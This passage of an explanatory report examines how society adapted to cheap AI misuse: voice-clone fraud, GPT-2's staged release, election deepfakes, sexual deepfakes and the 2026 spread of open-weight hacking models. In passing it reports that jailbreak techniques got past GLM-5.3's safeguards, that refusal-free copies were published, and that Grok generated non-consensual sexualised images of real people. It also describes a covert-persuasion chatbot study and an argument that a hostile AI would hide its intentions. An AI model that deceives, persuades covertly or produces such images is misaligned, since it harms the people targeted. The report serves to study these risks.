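UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payments have taught people how real banks behave. The advice "Your bank will never ask you to move money to a safe account" is useful whether the caller's voice is real or cloned.

The table is weaker evidence about voice clones than it looks. A criminal posing as a bank employee has little need for a clone, since the customer doesn't know what the employee sounds like. Impersonating a chief executive depends most on a familiar voice, but banks recorded only 197 such cases in 2025, and many of them probably began with an email. A single fraud the size of Arup's would have more than quadrupled that year's losses from this type of fraud. Criminals can also use clones of celebrities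 to advertise fake investments, which are the largest category of fraud and one of the fastest-growing.

One recent warning sign is that the share of APP losses from scams that began by phone or text rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in the first half of 2026. A few large cases could explain the rise, so it is too early to say whether voice cloning contributed.

### What protects a family

PCBB's *Voice Clones and Bank Fraud* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who got a phone call from someone using a clone of his son's voice. The caller sounded upset and falsely said he had been in a car accident and needed $25,000 to stay out of jail. The man withdrew the cash and handed it to someone who claimed to be his son's lawyer.

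Few of the defences above could have helped him. The bank had no receiving account to check, and even in Britain the refund rule covers only bank transfers. The bank could have intervened only when he withdrew the money.

Which?, a British consumer group, advises people to check any claim with the person involved, using contact details they already trust. A parent who gets a call in their son's voice, for example, can hang up and call him. A careful criminal will have an excuse ready for why the son can't be reached, such as a broken phone or a police officer who has taken it away. The parent can then call the son's partner or flatmate, or look up the police station's number independently.

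In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word. If a scammer calls a parent using a clone of their son's voice, the word works however good the clone is, because the software doesn't copy what the son knows. The word has to be something strangers can't find online, which rules out a pet's name, and the parent must wait for the caller to say it. A son who really has been in an accident may forget the word, so if the caller gets it wrong, the parent should still call the son back.

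Family impersonation is still a small part of the fraud reported by one large British bank. Santander (2026) reports that "Hi Dad" scams took £160,000 from its UK customers in the first half of 2026, while its male customers lost more than £22 million to scams of all kinds. Many "Hi Dad" scams arrive as text messages from a supposed new number and involve no voice.

But a family has no manager to enforce a rule, and nobody practises for a call like the one in Los Angeles. Training barely changed how often hospital staff clicked on phishing links, so advice alone probably won't help frightened parents much more. Banks can help by asking a few questions before handing over an unusually large amount of cash, or by letting customers name a relative for staff to call first. Either would have given the father in Los Angeles a chance to learn that his son was safe.

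## Did text and image generators become less harmful as they became cheap?

Like voice fraud, fake news stories and faked political videos work only if somebody believes them. But a fake sexual image of a real person can do harm even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Tools for making all of these have become almost free since 2019, with very different results.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

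In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI withheld the full model because people might misuse it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing.

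GPT-2 was impressive for its time but unreliable. It wrote reasonable text about half the time on topics that were common in its training data, such as Brexit. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the full size. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how it then released larger versions, for a total of four over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the risks. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. This was a deliberate adaptation buffer, years before Toner named the idea. OpenAI knew the buffer would be short because other researchers could build the same model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that five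 other groups did so within about six months. By then, OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles, but OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released.

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Few people would spend even $73, since GPT-2 itself is free to download.

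GPT-2's marginal risk is now close to zero, because anyone who wants a fake news article can get a far better one from a free chatbot. A model's marginal risk can fall simply because a more dangerous model has replaced it, without anyone becoming safer.

### Four explanations for a warning that did not come true

Society may have adapted to machine-written text before it could do much harm, or OpenAI may have overestimated the danger. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the tool, or may have skipped it and waited for something better. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each would leave different evidence.

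| Explanation | What one would expect to see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Society adapted | Many attempts, with a falling share of successes | Compare people who have the new defences with people who don't |
| The danger was overestimated | Little harm even where nobody had prepared | Study the earliest attempts, or run experiments on people without warning |
| Attackers were slow | Few attempts at first and many later | Keep counting attempts for years after the release |
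| Attackers moved to better tools | Little misuse of the old model and much more of its successors | Find out which tools attackers used |

How to respond to the next warning depends on which explanation is right. If society adapted, another delay might work just as well. If there was never any danger, the delay achieved little. If attackers were slow, the harm may still come. And if they moved to better tools, the lack of harm from GPT-2 is no reason to think later models are safe.

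Adaptation can't explain much of the lack of reported GPT-2 misuse in 2019, since society barely changed in the six months before OpenAI reported that it had found none. It seems more likely that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals. Users still had to generate several versions, throw out the bad ones and correct the rest, and propagandists could already hire writers.

The fear of automated spam did come true later, when spammers started using better models, as Barracuda's figures show. But spam defences, most of them older than GPT-2, kept inboxes usable.

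Fake news is a less reassuring case. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a Clemson University researcher who said that legitimate outlets had published the stories because they seemed authentic. This closely matches the first item on OpenAI's 2019 list, and the editors who ran the stories had evidently not adapted. However, publication doesn't show that the stories changed anyone's mind, and OpenAI could stop the operation because the operatives were using its service.

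### Election deepfakes in 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI-generated images, audio and video to mislead voters on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, checked this expectation against every 2024 case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some were parodies, and others were open attempts to improve a campaign. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out what he typed. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars.

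Cruder fakes were also more common than AI-generated ones. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Edits of this kind appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in one collection of false claims about the US election. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reports that the fake Biden call took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, yet nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest falsehoods in the last weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread without AI.

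Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the supply of falsehoods was never the main limit. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and they don't care much about production quality. A million extra fakes would compete for the same readers, most of whom already agree with them. In the harm formula, *N* could rise greatly while *s*, the chance that a fake changes a person's vote, stayed tiny with or without new defences.

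This is good evidence that the danger was overestimated, but it has gaps. A database of known cases leaves out any fake that nobody noticed. The cost comparison covers one video at a time, and hiring actors is cheap for a single clip but expensive for 10,000 versions aimed at different voters. And, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, the argument about demand applies best to close, polarised races in which both parties already reach most voters.

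### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a much larger test. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 campaign. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project had counted 220 such ads by mid-October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the later total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. These figures are all undercounts, because advertisers can use AI without admitting it or leaving visible signs.

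This growth supports the idea that attackers were slow to adopt the tools. It was quiet in 2024 partly because campaigns had hardly begun to use them. Many of the new ads weren't deceptive, but some were. PolitiFact describes six ads that one group posted to mock James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which a lifelike copy of him made statements he had never made.

More AI fakes don't seem to have done more harm, at least to election results. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won although he was among the most deepfaked candidates in the country. About 90% of the AI-generated ads came from groups allied with the Republicans, who lost heavily. This is weak evidence about the effect of any single ad, since the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, but it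 counts against the fear that AI fakes could decide an election on their own.

The spending figures also support Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution. By October, advertisers had spent an average of more than $600,000 on each AI-generated ad. AI can make a video very cheaply, but it doesn't make television time or online placement cheaper.

Experiments give little support to the idea that voters have become harder to fool. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that people in a study at Utah Valley University rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most of the chatbots it tested couldn't identify AI-generated media either, even when they had made it themselves. Some campaign operatives were more optimistic. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), they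 said that most voters could now tell real from fake, and that a campaign caught deceiving them risked a backlash.

Fear of a backlash is a more plausible form of adaptation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to flatter their own side, to limit the legal and reputational risk. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, and some of the reasons for it are new. About 30 states now restrict AI in campaign ads or require a label, and the consultant who commissioned the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. But politicians had reasons to avoid being caught lying long before AI, and only 27% of the AI-generated ads counted by October carried a disclaimer.

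To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know who saw each fake, who believed it and whether that changed from one election to the next. But social media companies have cut off access to much of the large-scale data that would show this, as researchers at New York University explain in an article for Brookings. The calm elections are therefore better evidence that people overestimated the danger than that society learned to cope with it. They also reveal little about slower damage, such as people dismissing real evidence as fake.

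### Today's models are far more persuasive than GPT-2

GPT-2's harmless record is a poor guide to current models, because they can do much more than write a plausible article. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both results go beyond anything on OpenAI's 2019 list.

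In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

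The difference suggests that AI's persuasive ability is real but hard to use on people who haven't agreed to a debate. A campaign would have to get voters to argue with its chatbot, and there is little sign that many would. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts. This protection comes from habits, which can change. If people start to discuss politics with chatbots as they do with friends, the 21-point result will matter much more, and none of the defences against fake videos will help.

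### Sexual deepfakes became cheaper and more harmful

The argument that fakes were already cheap doesn't hold for sexual images. A political campaign can easily pay a video editor a few hundred dollars, but that price is enough to stop most teenagers who want a fake nude picture of a classmate, and so is the embarrassment of asking someone to make it. An app that makes the picture privately in seconds removes both obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan don't extend their reassurance to these images, which they count among the real dangers of AI.

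In 2019, the year of GPT-2, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Most people still lacked the skill to make one. That changed after August 2022, when Stability AI introduced its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company planned to offer the model through its own service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Anyone with a copy could run the model at home, switch off its filter and train it further on photographs of one person.

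The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and has them taken down, found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category under British law. Some of the rise reflects better technology, since convincing AI video was rare before 2025. The IWF can count only what it finds, but a 260-fold increase in a year is too large to attribute to more thorough searching. Some of the children in such material don't exist, but offenders also use pictures of real children, including victims of earlier abuse.

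In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in bikinis and underwear, and it doesn't show how many of the people were real or had consented. Even if only a small fraction were real people who had not consented, Grok would still have harmed a great many people.

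X first limited the feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. X acted under pressure from society, but Bernardi and colleagues don't count changes to the AI service itself as adaptation. Nobody could have made the same changes to copies of Stable Diffusion on home computers.

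### Laws that arrived after the tools

The main American response is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. It bans publishing an intimate image of someone, real or AI-generated, without their consent, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The first conviction came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to several offences, including publishing AI-generated sexual images.

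Britain has treated realistic fake images of child abuse as illegal since 1994, so it didn't need a new law to prosecute people who made them with AI. Adults had less protection. In June 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, but the law took effect only in February 2026, after the Grok episode. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027, almost five years after Stable Diffusion's public release, to criminalise making and publishing such images.

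### Why adaptation lagged

A bank can require passkeys and a company can require a call back to prevent fraud, but a person has no similar protection against fake images of themselves. One ordinary photograph is enough to make one. To avoid the risk, a girl would have to stay out of class photographs and persuade all her friends not to post pictures of her.

Scepticism doesn't protect the victims of fake nude pictures either, because such a picture humiliates its victim even if every viewer knows a machine made it. Labels and detection software therefore do little good, though they can help with a fake video of a politician, which voters can ignore once they learn it is fake. Almost every attempt to make a fake nude succeeds, so *s* in the harm formula is close to 1 and total harm rises with the number of images. If cheap apps enable ten times as many people to make such a picture, and the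 threat of prison deters half of them, there are still five times as many victims as before, assuming each person targets one victim.

The remaining protections are remedies, which start only after the victim has been harmed. A 48-hour limit is fast for a legal process, but a picture can spread through a school in an hour. Platforms can also store a digital fingerprint of a reported image and block further copies. This works well when people keep reposting the same photograph, but a generator can make a new picture, with a new fingerprint, faster than the victim can report the old one.

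Society has more hope of reducing the number of attempts. Many offenders know their victims, which makes them easier to identify than fraudsters abroad. Commercial "nudify" services also need web hosting, advertising and payment processing, much as the spammers' pharmacies did. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. Closing these sites makes the tool harder for a teenager with a phone to get, but it doesn't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

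## What happened when strong AI hacking ability became cheap in 2026?

Hacking should be one of the easier cases for adaptation, because a software company can repair a flaw before anyone attacks through it, whereas a teenager can do little to stop a classmate from making a fake picture of them. The events of 2026 were an unusually clear test of this. In April, Anthropic announced a model that was far better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and building exploits (working attacks that use a flaw), and gave access only to selected defenders. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that was about as good at building exploits. If the gap view is right, the harm since then should depend on how much defenders repaired in the months between.

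### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI hacking since 2023, ranks Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the biggest jumps in ability it has seen.

On 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used the delay to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

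In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference small enough to be due to chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

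Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular, a security research firm, tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models.

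GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best models of April, but by September newer models were stronger. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The programmer jyn (2026), who collected these scores in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, pointed out that a smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, runs on hardware that costs about $5,000 to $15,000. People have already published copies of the smaller version that no longer refuse requests. It had no hacking scores, but jyn expected it to do about as well as the full model or slightly worse.

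### How AISI measured the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes freely available. For each leading open-weight model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their releases. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

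AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks and on simulated company networks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need a security expert, and each model had five attempts at each task. The main network had about 20 machines and required 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on the separate tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks.

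Open models were also cheaper for the same work. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Earlier closed model | Lag on separate tasks | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek's model cost about 1/45 as much as the model it matched. The saving was less useful on the long network attacks, where DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that had never been at the frontier. AISI based its cost comparison on advertised prices, but the cost of running a downloaded model varies.

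NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at hacking. AISI trusts its network results less than its task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. Those networks were also undefended, so a model that finishes one might still fail against a company that monitors its systems. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

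AISI also warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 matched it on Anthropic's exploit test in less than five months. The lag had stayed within AISI's range, but defenders had to prepare for a much larger change in that time than they would have a year earlier.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders had some warning before April. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025.

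Anthropic then used Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to look for flaws in important software. Participants found more than 10,000. OpenAI set up a similar programme called Daybreak and also runs one called Patch the Planet. Both companies were using the adaptation buffer much as Toner had proposed.

Anthropic also keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the early figures to a mailing list for open-source security. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

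| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every new patch. At the average patching rate in those months, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

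Most of the findings have yet to reach a maintainer. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94%. Anthropic says this human review limits how many it can report. It has also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without the outside check, which saves the firms time but leaves maintainers to weed out the false alarms.

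A maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down its reports. A patch, once released, protects only the people who install it.

Wrong severity ratings add to the work. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high-severity or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Mythos Preview produced five findings for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, but only one was a real security flaw.

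Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also noticed that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed only 202. He found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Still, by either the dashboard's or the ledger's count, maintainers had repaired only a small part of what Claude had found.

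In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, if an attacker and a defender each find 90% of the flaws and the defender repairs 12% of those it finds, the attacker can still use about 80. Few real programs will be that exposed. The 12% is a snapshot that includes very recent reports and excludes flaws that companies found and fixed in their own products. But it suggests that most known flaws were still unrepaired when the buffer ended.

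### When a fix arrives after the attack

Fixing a flaw can also draw attention to it, because open-source projects often publish the repaired code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users during this patch gap. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a visitor only had to open a web page for the site to be able to read files from their computer.

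The three Epoch AI researchers and their colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests. After that, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and none took more than 48. No AI provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work. Repeating the preparation would still be beyond a casual criminal, but it would be cheap for an organised group that could use the result against many people.

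Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but the attacks failed. They don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better model or better instructions might succeed. They also say the study doesn't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders overall. They had reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release. The fix should make further attacks of this kind harder.

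Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public just after one update, leaving users to wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to work out how to exploit the flaw can then use it for five. Daily updates would stop that attacker, but one who needs 12 hours would still have half a day. Ament and colleagues therefore also advise developers to keep a fix private until it is ready to go out. Browsers can update automatically, unlike many systems in power stations and hospitals.

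### Proofs that hold against any attacker

A developer can avoid this race for some flaws by proving that a program doesn't have them. Ordinary testing runs the program on many inputs and looks for failures, so it can miss an input that an attacker later finds. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

Formal verification has historically been too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Developers also have to update the proof whenever they change the code.

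This is prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, because even a much cleverer attacker can't cause a crash that a proof has ruled out.

A proof covers only the properties someone chose to prove, though. For example, a proof that a program never makes a memory error doesn't stop someone from stealing an administrator's password.

### Black October

In the third week of October, developers disclosed so many serious flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The worst two, together known as PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, cites an estimate that the two flaws affected more than 70% of the internet.

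Two security teams had used closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find the flaws. An outside audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers hadn't fixed it because they had more urgent problems and nobody could work out how to exploit it. AI made it exploitable, and may do the same for many other flaws that developers once reasonably ignored.

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, but brought it forward by a day after news of the flaws leaked. Silcock reports that attackers were exploiting the flaws before the fix came out. Many website owners shut down their servers. The disruption reached Wikimedia, the art site DeviantArt, much of the British government and Japanese banking systems. Weekly or even daily updates wouldn't have helped, because word spread before anyone could install a fix.

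In September, attackers also began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, one day after it was made public (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The same month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attacks through a GitLab flaw with the highest possible severity score and gave federal agencies three days to install the patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*).

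Two more flaws with the top score followed in October. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that installing the first patch, from 12 October, didn't protect against the second flaw. Arghire's *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (2026) describes how hackers used the first flaw against Alpine Linux, a small operating system that many online services rely on. Alpine's team rebuilt the server. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the team found that updating GitLab alone had left the flaw open, because it was in another program that GitLab uses.

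Some security experts think people overreacted. Silcock links to critics who say AI models produce many "exploits" that work only under unrealistic conditions, such as a server that already runs whatever code a stranger uploads. This criticism is a good reason not to judge the danger by the number of disclosed flaws, but it is less convincing about PHP2Shell if attackers were already using it.

### Would an open Mythos in April have been tolerable?

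On 6 October, two weeks before PHP2Shell, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that people had exaggerated the danger. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. Blanco likewise reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then.

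In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects in the spring, Lambert objected to the alarm about open models but said that cyberattacks were a much more tangible risk than the risks discussed in earlier debates.

After PHP2Shell, Lambert returned to his earlier claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous because he isn't a security expert. He also thought "fine" was the wrong word, because he expected an expensive and difficult period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software. The Wall Street Journal had reported that emergency security teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. While he was writing, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert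 thought this was a poor guide to whether AI was causing new harm, since crypto has a long history of hacks.

Some of Lambert's critics said nobody serious had predicted a disaster, and he answered with quotations from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Anthropic had written that the consequences if such abilities spread "could be severe". Lambert considered the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, and thought the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large online services.

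Other critics worry more about what comes next. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3's weak safeguards give malicious hackers significantly more power, though they accept that the model also helps defenders. In September, jyn guessed that defenders had about a year before an open model matched GPT-6 Astra, and thought installing patches would be harder than writing them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* defends a position close to Lambert's on different grounds. It argues that criminal hacking causes visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, so society can respond as the damage appears. A hostile superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so waiting for evidence would be a mistake. The argument about hacking fits how society dealt with early computer worms, but it is less reassuring if the first visible damage is a long power cut.

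By September, maintainers had repaired only a few hundred of the flaws that Claude had found in open-source software, which partly supports Lambert's case. If GLM-5.3 caused little harm in its first month, those repairs probably weren't the main reason, so a similar release in April might have caused similarly little harm. But maintainers may have repaired the most widely used programs first, and large companies may have fixed many more flaws without announcing them. Without the five-month delay, maintainers and companies would have had to make these repairs while attackers had the same tool.

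The other possibility is that attackers hadn't started using GLM-5.3 yet, as may have happened with fake political ads in 2024. Criminal groups need time to learn a new tool, and a break-in may stay secret for months. Lambert himself notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit the website.

Attribution is also hard, because nobody else sees what an open model does on a private machine. The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Black October doesn't show that there were any, either. Defenders found the PHP flaws with closed models, and the flaws would have caused trouble even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3.

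Total losses would be better evidence than attributions. If cheap AI has made hacking much more harmful, insurers should see more claims and more companies should report ransom demands, whichever model the attackers used. The FBI's complaint figures for 2026 should also help when they come out in 2027, although a single theft as large as the one suspected at Binance could distort them. Comparing software that updates itself with software that doesn't would be a better test of adaptation, because self-updating software should do better if hardening keeps losses down.

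The models that attackers can use will keep changing while defenders wait for those figures. At the end of October, Ament and colleagues wrote that the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were due out in early November. Early test results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the ones on Firefox.

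## How long does hardening take, and who is left exposed?

People who use Firefox or Chrome get most security fixes within about a week because their browsers update themselves. Many other computers stay vulnerable until somebody notices the problem and fixes it. Hardening therefore tends to start fast and then almost stop, and many small, old or poorly funded targets harden late or never.

### Heartbleed

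On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed. OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message to repeat, along with a number that gives the message's length. Vulnerable servers didn't check that number against the message's actual length. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the site's private encryption keys.

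Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that the Heartbleed flaw affected between 24% and 55% of popular sites that used encryption. All but five of the 100 most popular sites had installed the fix within a day, and all of the top 500 had within two days. Of the encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after eight weeks, with little progress after the first few weeks. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw less than 24 hours after its disclosure.

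Repairs slowed sharply after the first month, according to a separate count of all kinds of servers. Constantin (2014) reports that owners fixed almost 300,000 in that month and only about 9,000 in the next, leaving around 300,000 still vulnerable. If they had again fixed half of the remaining servers, they would have fixed about 150,000 in the second month.

Later counts come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability* (Paganini, 2017) reports 238,000 vulnerable systems in November 2015 and about 200,000 in January 2017. *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* (Kopriva, 2020) reports 204,878 almost four years later. Shodan's results can be out of date, but they don't suggest that the number was falling toward zero.

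Some owners who installed the fix were still exposed, because an attacker might already have copied their private key. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificate (the digital document that proves a site's identity) within a month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key and so gained nothing. A year after the disclosure, 74% of the large companies with affected systems had not taken every step to fix them, according to Venafi, a company that sells software for managing keys and certificates (Fortune, 2015).

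### The patch that came two months before WannaCry

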